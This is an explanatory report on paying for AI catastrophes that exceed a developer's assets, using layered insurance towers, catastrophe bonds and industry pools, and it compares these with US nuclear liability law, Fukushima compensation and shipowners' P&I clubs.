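# Catastrophe bonds and layered capital for AI harms larger than one firm can pay

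## Why one developer cannot cover a catastrophe, and how layers of cover work

A catastrophe bond is a security whose buyers lose some or all of their principal if a defined disaster occurs, and earn a high yield otherwise. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s to pass hurricane and earthquake risk to investors. The bonds usually form one part of a coverage tower, a stack of layers of cover in which each layer pays only after the one below it has run out. Such towers cover nuclear power stations and oil tankers, where a single accident can cost more than the operator owns.

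Frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, may be in the same position. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon, or that brought down a power grid, could cause damage far exceeding everything its developer owns. Insurers and researchers have therefore begun to propose layered capital for AI too. Whether it would work depends on how much money the layers could hold and whether anyone can price the risk meaningfully.

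### The judgment-proof problem

In an invented example, a developer with $20 billion is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.10 × $200 billion, or $20 billion. But if the harm happens, a court can take only what the developer has, so the developer's expected payment is 0.10 × $20 billion, or $2 billion. The developer bears a tenth of the expected cost of its decision, and victims and taxpayers bear the rest. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the harm it causes exceeds its assets and insurance, so it cannot pay a court award in full.

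When a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, victims go uncompensated, and the developer has less reason to be careful beforehand. Suppose a testing programme would cost $3 billion and halve the chance of disaster, from 10% to 5%. It would reduce expected harm by $10 billion, so it is well worth having. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected payment falls only from $2 billion to $1 billion. A firm that considered only its legal bill would skip the programme. Courts cannot fix this by awarding more, because even with an award of $400 billion the firm could still lose only $20 billion.

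The example leaves out managers' other reasons for care, such as their reputations and a wish not to kill anyone. Those reasons would exist without liability law, and the law stops adding to them once the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets.

The law could require the developer to post a bond in advance, backed by collateral. Collateral is safe assets set aside so that a promised payment can be made whatever happens to the payer. It would stop the firm from spending the $20 billion before the disaster, but it would not produce the other $180 billion.

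### Why market value is not money for victims

The leading developers are much richer than the firm in the example, and at least one has enough money to pay for many disasters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its stock-market listing on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of that document, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

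Nothing obliges Anthropic to hold any of its cash as collateral for people its models might injure, and Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times that cash. In a bankruptcy, injured people would ordinarily rank with unpaid suppliers, behind any secured lenders. How much they recovered would depend on when the disaster came and how much of the cash the company had by then put into contracts for chips and electricity.

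The value of a company's shares is larger but less useful. Most of a fast-growing firm's share price is an estimate of profits it has not yet earned, and share values and cash can move in different directions. Anthropic's accounts show a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because the company's rising stock forced it to revalue notes it had issued, and that its cash flow over the same months was positive by $3.9 billion.

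A developer's ability to pay victims depends on its share price when they need the money. Suppose a developer has a market value of $1 trillion, made up of $50 billion in cash and $950 billion in expected future profits. Its model causes $200 billion of harm. Regulators withdraw the model, customers leave, and expected future profits fall by 90%, to $95 billion. The firm is now worth $145 billion before it pays anybody, and it owes $200 billion. It might try to sell new shares, but a $100 billion investment would raise its worth to only $245 billion. After the firm paid the victims, even an investor who received every share would hold $45 billion of value for $100 billion, so nobody would invest. The existing shareholders lose their stake, but limited liability means they owe nothing more. Victims get the $50 billion in cash and perhaps something from later profits.

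The result depends on the assumption that the disaster destroys 90% of the firm's future profits. If it destroyed only half, the firm would still be worth $525 billion and could raise the $200 billion without much difficulty. Market value can therefore help pay for a harm that the business survives, but a business seems least likely to survive a catastrophe caused by its main product.

### The four layers

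If one firm's money runs out, other sources have to cover the remaining losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study by a large group of insurers, brokers, academics and AI company staff, argues that the ordinary insurance market will not cover the most extreme AI risks, including weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI systems. It lists several possible remedies, namely a mutual for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability regimes and government backstops. Together with the developer's own collateral, these suggest four layers of cover.

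The developer's collateral sits at the bottom and pays first. Above it is an industry pool, most likely a mutual, which is an insurer owned by the firms it insures. The pool can collect premiums in advance, but it can also bill its members after a loss, up to an agreed limit, which is called retrospective assessment. Assessment costs members little in years without a large loss because they don't have to set money aside. But they must be able to pay when billed, and a disaster that ruined one AI company might well cut the value of the others in the same week.

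Catastrophe bonds make up the third layer, which is funded in advance. Investors hand over their principal when they buy the bond, and it stays in safe assets until the bond matures or a trigger (the event or measurement that makes the bond pay out) releases it. The top layer is the state backstop, a government's commitment to pay, or share, losses above what the private layers hold. Ordinary insurers can also take part of the lower layers and pass some of that risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

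Two numbers define each layer. The attachment point, A, is the loss at which the layer starts to pay. The exhaustion point, E, is the loss at which it has paid all it holds. For a total loss L, the layer pays

min(E − A, max(0, L − A)).

The inner part, L − A, is the amount by which the loss exceeds the layer's starting point. Taking the larger of that and zero means the layer pays nothing if the loss never reaches it. Taking the smaller of the result and E − A, the layer's full size, caps the payment at that size.

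Suppose the $20 billion developer posts everything it owns as collateral, and the tower above it reaches $175 billion. A $100 billion loss then passes through the layers as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Layer | A | E | Calculation for L = 100 | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's collateral | 0 | 20 | min(20, 100) | 20 |
| Industry pool | 20 | 60 | min(40, 80) | 40 |
| Catastrophe bonds | 60 | 75 | min(15, 40) | 15 |
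| State backstop | 75 | 175 | min(100, 25) | 25 |

The four payments add up to the loss. A $50 billion loss would have taken $30 billion from the pool and none of the bondholders' principal. A $200 billion loss, as in the first example, would have emptied every layer and left $25 billion unpaid. A tower increases the size of loss that can be paid in full, but a large enough loss will still exceed it.

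L also includes only the loss that courts or contracts recognise, which can be a small part of the damage. Trout and colleagues describe a worst case in which an AI catastrophe causes about $100 billion of direct damage but erases several trillion dollars of economic output. The shock sets off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw cover, much as they withdrew terrorism insurance after September 11, 2001, which froze construction projects. Courts do not generally award damages for a slower economy, so L would exclude most of the lost output.

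The tower does not by itself give the developer a reason to be careful. In the $200 billion case the three upper layers pay out $155 billion, which at a probability of 10% is an expected $15.5 billion. If the developer gets this cover free, or at a flat fee that is the same for safe and reckless firms, the $3 billion testing programme still saves it only $1 billion. If it instead pays a premium equal to the expected payout, its total expected cost is $17.5 billion, made up of the $15.5 billion premium and the $2 billion it expects to lose in collateral. Halving the risk then saves it $8.75 billion, far more than the programme costs. If the pool and the bondholders charge premiums equal to their expected payouts but the state charges nothing, the saving drops to $3.75 billion, which is only slightly more than the programme costs. The layers can therefore pay victims whatever the premiums are,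 but they give the developer a reason to be careful only if its premiums follow its risk, and that requires somebody who can tell a 10% chance from a 5% one.

### What insurers will cover today

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that, given the scale of harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover it (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) gives the wording as capacity or expertise, so insurers may lack skill as well as money. Anthropic also admitted that the policies it already holds "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

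This passage should not be given too much weight. Companies list every hazard their lawyers can think of in the risk section of a prospectus, because investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. The warning is not based on an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost or what insurers could pay.

Still, developers' cover has already proved too small for losses far short of a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance did not pay for all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers adds that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to bear other parties' losses without limit. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the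 Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. That is a fifth of Anthropic's settlement and 0.15 percent of the $200 billion in the example.

Cover for the businesses that use AI is shrinking too. Most existing policies date from before generative AI and do not mention it. They might therefore have to pay for AI losses that nobody priced or meant to include, which insurers call silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, released forms that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*), and in October brokers were telling clients to check whether their own cover still applied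 (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*).

Some insurers have gone further than the standard forms and filed their own exclusions with state regulators. At least six large insurers had done so by April, according to *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026). CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during 2026, and cites press reports that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and CSIS thinks most policies in force still cover it, so the full effect would come as policies renew. The law firm Fenwick also sees insurers moving from silence on AI to explicit terms, which exclude it more often than they cover it. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion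 and uncertainty" and asked for something more nuanced (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use a model, such as a bank or a hospital, but they also matter in a catastrophe that starts with the developer. After a disaster, people would sue everyone in the chain, and the insurance of the businesses that had deployed the model would be one source of compensation. Each exclusion makes that source a little smaller.

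The reasons for the withdrawal explain why more ordinary insurance will not solve the problem. CSIS applies nine tests of insurability that the industry has used since the 1980s and finds that generative AI fails three outright. Nobody can bound the largest possible loss, there is too little history to show how often losses occur, and the insurer cannot see which models a customer runs or how well the customer controls them. Accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses on many policies at once, underlies these failures. An insurer survives by holding thousands of policies that rarely produce losses at the same time. But according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a single defect could affect a large share of an insurer's customers on the same day.

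In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view by checking 55 kinds of AI threat, from hallucination (a model's confident false statements) to hijacked software agents, against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Most of the threats proved to be familiar liability or cyber risks brought about by a new tool. The researchers judged only dependence on a few models to be a really new problem for insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said that insurers might absorb a very large AI loss at one customer, but could not readily price a mistake at a model provider that hit many customers at once.

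Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against a decline in a model's performance as conditions change. Leung and colleagues list 14 such products and endorsements, including cover from Armilla for hallucinations and other AI liability and from Coalition for the costs of deepfake fraud. They warn that the list is based on what insurers publicly claim to cover, and the contracts may pay for less. In June 2026, the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. CSIS puts the highest limits at only $25 million to $50 million per customer. Meeting a $100 billion loss would take 2,000 policies at $50 million each, all paying in full.

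Trout and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers build shared databases of incidents, common standards and models of how AI losses could accumulate. Cristian Trout and several co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells this kind of insurance, and that would give them a reason to be optimistic about what the market can cover. Yet they too leave catastrophic losses outside it. A limit of a few billion dollars per customer would be much higher than today's limits, but would pay for only a few percent of a $100 billion loss.

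### Liability as the source of demand

More supply would not be enough without demand for the cover. A firm buys liability insurance to protect assets that it would otherwise lose in court or owe under a contract. If no law makes it liable and no customer demands a promise to pay, it has nothing to protect. A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure even when it is liable. For the developer with $20 billion, insuring the $180 billion of possible harm above its assets would cost at least $18 billion at a 10% risk. This would save its shareholders nothing, because they would never have paid for that part of the harm. The insurance would benefit only the victims, who are not the ones buying it.

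This is why large liability cover often depends on a legal requirement. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. Nearly all major terminals require oil tankers to have liability insurance before they dock. The United States and its European allies used this requirement against Iran in 2012. They cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, so most of the world's tankers could no longer carry it, and Iran's exports plummeted.

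For AI, the liability itself is still in dispute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed one way to create it in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Its model bill would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The rule would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. If several developers had a part in the model, each would be liable for the whole sum but could recover shares from the others. Developers could no longer use contracts to shift the cost to their customers.

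A law like this would give developers a reason to insure the assets they have, but it would not make them insure against losses larger than those assets. The institute's list of key provisions includes no duty to carry cover or post collateral, and a developer with $20 billion in assets could lose at most $20 billion, however strict the liability. American nuclear power law combines the operator's liability with two compulsory layers of cover.

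## Nuclear power: the Price-Anderson Act and the bill for Fukushima

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies in the United States to hold large quantities of nuclear fuel. Many still hesitated to build reactors because an accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. Power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law limited their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to meet that demand and to make sure that there would be money to compensate victims. Under the Act, the government agreed to pay up to $500 million in claims on the operator's behalf, known as federal indemnity, on top of the insurers' $60 million. The Act limited liability for any one accident to the total, $560 million.

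The government's share later fell to zero for large reactors. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) traces the change in a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. From 1965, every extra dollar of private cover reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar. In 1975 Congress introduced retrospective assessment, under which the owner of each large reactor in the country would owe a share of the claims after a large accident, up to a maximum of between $2 million and $5 million. The 80th such reactor received its licence in November 1982. At $5 million each, 80 reactors could owe $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance covered the full $560 million limit. Federal indemnity for large reactors then ended, and the limit has since grown with the industry's own cover.

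### What each layer holds

Each nuclear site must carry as much private liability insurance as insurers will sell on reasonable terms, currently $500 million. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of American insurance and reinsurance companies. The pool's *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a single lifetime limit for the site, so a payment for one accident reduces what is left for the next. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, this policy cost about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor, or 0.22% of the cover. If all the premiums went to claims, they would cover a full $500 million loss at each site about once in 450 years.

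Claims above $500 million go to the owners of all the large reactors in equal shares per reactor. The current regulations, which the eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* sets out as of July 2026, limit the bill to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident and to $24.714 million in any one year. The NRC must raise both figures with inflation at least every five years, and *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023), its latest adjustment, raised the total from $131.056 million. In July 2025 the pool had 95 reactors, made up of 94 in operation and one retired unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part. The arithmetic is then:

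95 × $158.026 million = $15.01 billion in total

95 × $24.714 million = $2.35 billion a year

158.026 ÷ 24.714 = 6.4 years

Collecting the whole sum would therefore take seven yearly payments, the last smaller than the others. If a court finds that claims may exceed that sum, the NRC can add a 5% surcharge of about $7.9 million per reactor, raising another $0.75 billion. The tower is as follows, in billions of dollars.

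| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | 0 | 0.5 | American Nuclear Insurers |
| Retrospective assessments | 0.5 | 15.5 | Owners of all 95 reactors |
| 5% surcharge | 15.5 | 16.3 | The same owners |
| Action by Congress | 16.3 | None set | Whoever Congress chooses |

Insurers supply about 3% of the $16.3 billion, and the industry promises to cover the rest through assessments. Premiums could hardly have built a fund of that size. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, and Arceneaux and colleagues counted 56 sites in 2020, so premiums come to roughly $84 million a year. Saving $15 billion at that rate would take almost 180 years, even with no claims. Assessments remove the need to save in advance, but the size of the pool then depends on how many reactors are in it. Operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, and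 each one that leaves the pool reduces the cover by $158 million.

Above $16.3 billion, the Act sets out a procedure for Congress to follow but does not specify an amount to pay. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one plan for compensating everyone in full. The President must also suggest sources of money, which may include new taxes on the nuclear industry or on anyone else. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary, but the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) points out that the law does not specify where the money would come from. The Act also leaves Congress free to tax reactor owners for the excess, so they might end up paying more than their liability limit.

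The European arrangement under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, is smaller but specifies the state's share. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists minimum layers of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together. These total €1.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the American total. European victims have a firmer claim on government money than American victims do, but the two government layers add up to only €800 million.

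### Why the operator bears all the liability, up to a limit

The Price-Anderson Act requires a reactor's owner to assume all liability for damage to the public from an accident, whether the mistake was the owner's, the reactor designer's, a valve maker's or an inspecting engineer's. Lawyers call this channelling. It reassured suppliers, who could otherwise have been ruined by claims over a part worth a few thousand dollars.

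Channelling also increases the cover that insurers can offer. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose at most $40 million in one accident. If the power company, the designer, the valve maker and the inspectors each need a policy, all four could claim at once, so the insurer can offer each of them only $10 million. With one liable party, it can put the whole $40 million into one policy. Channelling therefore limits accumulation risk, and ordinary American insurers limit it further by excluding nuclear accidents from all their property and liability policies. The Act's compulsory cover takes over those losses, but no similar cover exists for the losses that AI exclusions leave out.

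In exchange for limited liability, operators gave up most of their defences. Since Congress amended the Act in 1966, victims of a severe release have not had to prove that anyone was careless. They must still show that they suffered an injury or loss, what it cost, and that the radioactive release caused it. Causation can be difficult to prove, because a cancer caused by radiation looks much like any other cancer.

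Insurers needed the limit too. As with generative AI today, nobody in 1957 knew how large the biggest loss could be. Congress limited the liability, which left the possible harm as large as before. An insurer could then work out the most it might have to pay, and victims of a larger accident would have to rely on Congress for compensation beyond the limit.

### What the tower paid after Three Mile Island

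The largest test so far came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the NRC, insurers had $140 million available, although Arceneaux and colleagues give the required cover as $160 million. The insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Their adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not use. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

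The whole bill came to about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million, or about 41%, went to expenses. Cleaning up the reactor cost much more, about $973 million over 12 years, but that loss was the plant owner's and fell outside the Act. The NRC responded by requiring each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged plant. Only the industry's own mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, provides this insurance.

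From 1957 to 2018, insurers paid about $522 million in losses and expenses over 243 alleged incidents, most of them under policies that the Act requires. The site insurance therefore has a long record of paying small claims. The assessments, which could require a power company to pay $158 million for an accident at another company's plant, have never been charged because damage to the public has never exceeded the site insurance.

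### The dispute over the limit

Critics of the Act call its liability limit a subsidy. They argue that reactor owners would pay more if they had to insure fully against the worst accident, so the limit makes nuclear electricity look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims a sure source of money at little cost to taxpayers, and that the industry would not exist without it. The Congressional Research Service reports both positions without endorsing either.

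The size of the subsidy depends on how often accidents would exceed $16.3 billion, and by how much. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5% over ten years, or about 0.5% a year, which makes sense only as a figure for all American reactors together. They also collected plant owners' estimates of the most extreme accident's off-site cost, which range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. At the top of the range, the limit would leave $40.5 billion unpaid. If every core-damage accident cost that much, the expected unpaid loss would be 0.005 × $40.5 billion, or about $200 million a year. Divided among 95 reactors, that is $2.1 million a year each, nearly twice what a single-reactor site pays for its insurance.

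The assumption is far too pessimistic, since Three Mile Island damaged a core and cost the public $42 million. If one core-damage accident in ten reached $56.8 billion, the figure would fall to about $0.2 million per reactor. If one in ten reached $200 billion, nearer the full cost of Fukushima, it would be about $1 million. These sums are small compared with the revenue of a large reactor. But a private insurer would charge more than the expected loss for such an uncertain risk, and there have been too few real accidents to test the engineering models behind the probabilities.

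Supporters have good evidence for saying that private cover was not available. The law makes every site buy the most that insurers will sell on reasonable terms, so insurers would have had guaranteed customers for any extra cover they offered. They offered $60 million in 1957, roughly $540 million in 2019 dollars. The $500 million they offer now is worth less than that, even after almost seventy years with only one large claim. Nearly all the growth in the American tower has come from reactor owners' promises to pay one another's claims.

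It is still an open question who should bear the losses that insurers refuse. Without the Act, a power company with $10 billion of assets that caused a $50 billion accident could pay its victims at most $10 billion plus its insurance. Under the Act, they can claim $16.3 billion and then ask Congress for the rest. These victims lose nothing from the Act's limit on liability, because the company could never have paid more than the limit. Critics have a better case if they compare the Act with a law that made the industry pay for the whole accident over time, as Japan has tried to do with Fukushima.

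The Act does little to make the owner who caused the accident pay more than other reactor owners. If an accident used up the whole tower, the owner of the damaged reactor would owe $165.9 million including the surcharge, about 1% of the total, and the owner of every other reactor would owe the same. The assessments don't depend on how safely each plant runs. A reactor owner still has strong reasons to avoid a meltdown, since it would lose a plant worth billions and perhaps its licence, but having to pay a share of the victims' claims adds little to that incentive.

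### Insurers as inspectors

Someone other than the courts therefore has to press for safety, and Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that nuclear insurers have done so. Accidents are too rare to price from statistics, so the insurers model how one might happen and send specialist engineers to inspect the plants. They share their findings with the owners, who cannot take the advice to a rival insurer because there is none. The industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it set up after Three Mile Island. When one power company did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

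Trout wants a similar regime for the developers of frontier AI models, covering what the paper calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit and without proof of fault, and would have to insure against that liability. Developers that underestimate the danger will tend to build faster and may win the market, a pattern economists call the winner's curse. Compulsory insurance addresses this by turning part of an uncertain future loss into a premium that developers must pay now, even if they doubt the risk.

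The inspections took place, and the dismissal of executives shows that the industry's institute could hurt a careless member. It is harder to know how much the insurers improved safety, because the NRC was also writing rules for the same plants and inspecting them. Trout does not claim that insurance can replace such a regulator, but does suggest that insurers might currently be more effective than public agencies.

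The amount of money is a larger difficulty. Trout argues that the limit should be well above what a developer could pay from its own assets, and mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the limit would probably make developers build less without making them more careful. That is 400 times the $500 million that insurers provide for a nuclear site. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity and leaves strictly uninsurable risks to government, but nuclear insurers have all pooled theirs for decades and still provide only that much. A tower anywhere near $200 billion would have to rely mostly on other layers.

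### Fukushima: a loss above every private layer

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a 45-foot tsunami struck the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast, and three reactors released radioactive material. Japanese law also makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault, but sets no limit on their liability. Courts are still applying the rule. Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026) reports that in September a court awarded about ¥90 million to 103 evacuees and their relatives, and found that the government was not responsible for the accident.

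TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but the law required it to hold only ¥120 billion of cover for each nuclear site. Private nuclear policies in Japan excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so operators bought cover for those from the state under an indemnity contract. TEPCO (2026) reported in August 2026 that it had received ¥188.9 billion from this cover, more than the requirement for one site because the tsunami also caused an emergency at its nearby Fukushima Daini plant. It had also received ¥11,552.4 billion in grants from a state body created after the accident. The cover arranged before the accident therefore supplied 1.6% of the combined ¥11.74 trillion (about $78 billion at 150 yen to the dollar).

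TEPCO had paid ¥11.55 trillion in compensation by April 2025, including decontamination costs, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). Companies and the self-employed received ¥7.41 trillion, almost two-thirds of the total. Individuals received ¥3.54 trillion, and people who had left their homes without an official order received a further ¥0.45 trillion. In its latest business plan, TEPCO expects total compensation to reach ¥13.67 trillion, according to a summary by Japan IR (2026). Wider estimates of the damage are higher, and Arceneaux and colleagues put it above $200 billion in 2011 dollars.

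TEPCO had unlimited liability and could not have paid this from its own resources, so it would have gone bankrupt without outside help. In the same summary, the company forecasts ordinary income of ¥168.3 billion for the 2026 financial year. The expected bill equals 81 years of profit at that level.

Within months of the accident, Japan's parliament created an institution to keep TEPCO solvent, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). The government gives the NDF special bonds, which the NDF cashes as TEPCO needs money for claims. The NDF passes the cash to TEPCO as a grant, so TEPCO does not have to record a debt that would make it insolvent. The NDF then collects a special contribution from TEPCO and a yearly general contribution from all of Japan's nuclear operators, and returns the money to the treasury. The grants work much like an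 interest-free loan to the industry, with taxpayers paying the interest.

In 2012 the NDF also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares and took control of the company. Private investors would have had no reason to buy them, but a government may want such a firm to keep running power stations and paying claims. The purchase kept TEPCO in business but did not give it enough money to pay for the accident.

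The general contribution is a retrospective assessment that Japan introduced only after the loss. American reactor owners know in advance that they could each owe up to $158 million for another company's accident, whereas Japanese operators learned of their share afterward, when they could least afford it. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan was offline, and the companies had to import fuel to replace the lost power. They could recover much of the contribution through electricity prices, so households also paid part of TEPCO's bill. AI developers would have less certain customers than a regional power company, especially if the public had just lost confidence in their product.

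The American tower would also have fallen short at Fukushima, though the size of the gap depends on whether the three damaged reactors count as one incident or three. If they counted as one, the industry's cover would be $16.3 billion, about a fifth of what TEPCO has received so far. The Congressional Research Service treats them as three incidents at one site. On that reading, the NRC could bill every reactor owner three times, which would raise the limit to $47.8 billion and the yearly bill to as much as 3 × $24.7 million, or about $74 million per reactor. Arceneaux and colleagues studied the finances of selected owners and found that they could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. The NRC could postpone part of the bills and charge interest, but victims would then have to wait even longer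 or rely on someone else to lend the money.

### How quickly the money arrives

A tower can have enough total capital and still pay people too late. In the first year after a very large American accident, the site insurance would provide $0.5 billion and the assessments up to $2.35 billion, for a total of up to $2.85 billion out of a nominal $16.3 billion. The NRC can start collecting the assessments only when claims exceed the site insurance or seem likely to. At an interest rate of 4%, seven yearly assessments totaling $15.0 billion, starting a year after the accident, are worth only about $13.0 billion on the day of the accident.

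Courts would slow the payments further. Once a judge finds that claims may exceed the limit, the insurers and reactor owners can pay out no more than 15% of it, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. This reserves money for people with illnesses such as cancer, which might appear decades after the accident, but it can delay money that families who have lost their homes need immediately.

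Collecting the assessments also depends on the owners' finances after the accident. Each owner must show every year that it could pay. Under the NRC's *Licensee guarantees of payment of deferred premiums*, it can place government securities in escrow as collateral, obtain a bond or credit from a financial company, or submit a certified statement that its cash flow or reserves would cover the bill within three months. The statement costs little, but it describes the company's finances before the accident. Some owners have little else to draw on. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by Congress's auditors, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies. If a company's only asset is one reactor, and regulators close that type of reactor after an accident elsewhere, it may have no income to pay its share.

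The Act uses public money to guard against such delays and defaults. Under FindLaw's *Commission guarantee and reimbursement agreements*, if an owner does not pay, the NRC pays on its behalf and then seeks repayment. The NRC can secure its claim against the plant and its revenue. If the yearly limit leaves too little for valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for the money or, where Congress has already approved it, borrow from the Treasury. Later assessments repay the advance with interest. Congress could therefore have the whole $15 billion paid in the first year if it acted quickly, but the Act does not set the money aside.

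Japan had to set up its lender after the disaster, and fifteen years later TEPCO was still applying for money about once a month. In July 2026, TEPCO (2026) reported its 171st request and ¥11,546.6 billion in grants received. When it reported its 172nd request in August, the total had risen by ¥5.8 billion. These payments reach victims only because the Japanese government can borrow cheaply and is willing to wait decades for the operators to repay it. An AI industry pool that relied on assessments would need a lender willing to wait as long, or enough collateral to pay victims while its members raised the cash.

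## Shipowners' clubs: a private tower that bills its members after a loss

Shipowners have a tower with no state layer. They insure one another through protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutuals that pay when a member's ship injures people, spills oil or damages other people's property. Twelve of these clubs form the International Group, which covers more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. One of the twelve, the UK P&I Club, had 6,952 ships on its books in 2026, according to its *Directors' Report & Financial Statements* (2026), and most of its directors are shipowners. Like American reactor owners, shipowners in the clubs agree to pay part of one another's largest losses after an accident, but there are thousands of them, and they set up the arrangement by contract.

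### Why commercial insurers left this business to the clubs

In the early nineteenth century, marine insurance mostly covered the ship and its cargo. An 1836 English case showed that a collision claim could easily bankrupt a shipowner, because the standard London policy did not pay for damage to the other vessel. Insurers then agreed to cover three-quarters of an owner's collision liability. They presumably left the last quarter with the owner to encourage care, according to *Protection and Indemnity (P&I) cover*, a guide by the Norwegian club Gard. An 1846 law also let the families of people killed in accidents sue.

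Commercial insurers did not want shipowners' liability claims, which were large, volatile and too new to price from past losses (Afroze, 2026). Shipowners founded the first protection club in 1855. In 1870 the *Westenhope* sank after leaving its agreed route, and its owners had to pay for the whole cargo even though their contract excused them. Clubs began covering cargo claims in 1874. Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* proposes similar pools for AI.

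An earlier kind of shipping mutual, the clubs that shipowners outside London formed in the eighteenth century to insure their hulls, had declined when careful owners found that they were subsidising careless ones. The careful owners moved to underwriters at Lloyd's, who priced each ship separately, and the clubs kept the ships that nobody else wanted. The International Group now restricts how far one club can undercut another's price to win a ship. A club that breaks the rules can lose its right to share that ship's claims with the others. European competition authorities have allowed these rules because the pool makes compensation more reliable.

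### The layers

The International Group's terms for the policy year that began in February 2026 divide a single claim into the following layers, in millions of dollars (reproduced in UK P&I Club, 2025). The top figure is Afroze's approximation for the previous year.

| Layer | Attachment point | Exhaustion point | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club retention | 0 | 10 | The shipowner's own club |
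| Pool | 10 | 100 | All 12 clubs |
| Reinsurance, layer 1 | 100 | 750 | Reinsurers and the clubs' own reinsurer |
| Reinsurance, layer 2 | 750 | 1,500 | Reinsurers |
| Reinsurance, layer 3 | 1,500 | 2,350 | Reinsurers |
| Collective overspill cover | 2,350 | 3,350 | Reinsurers |
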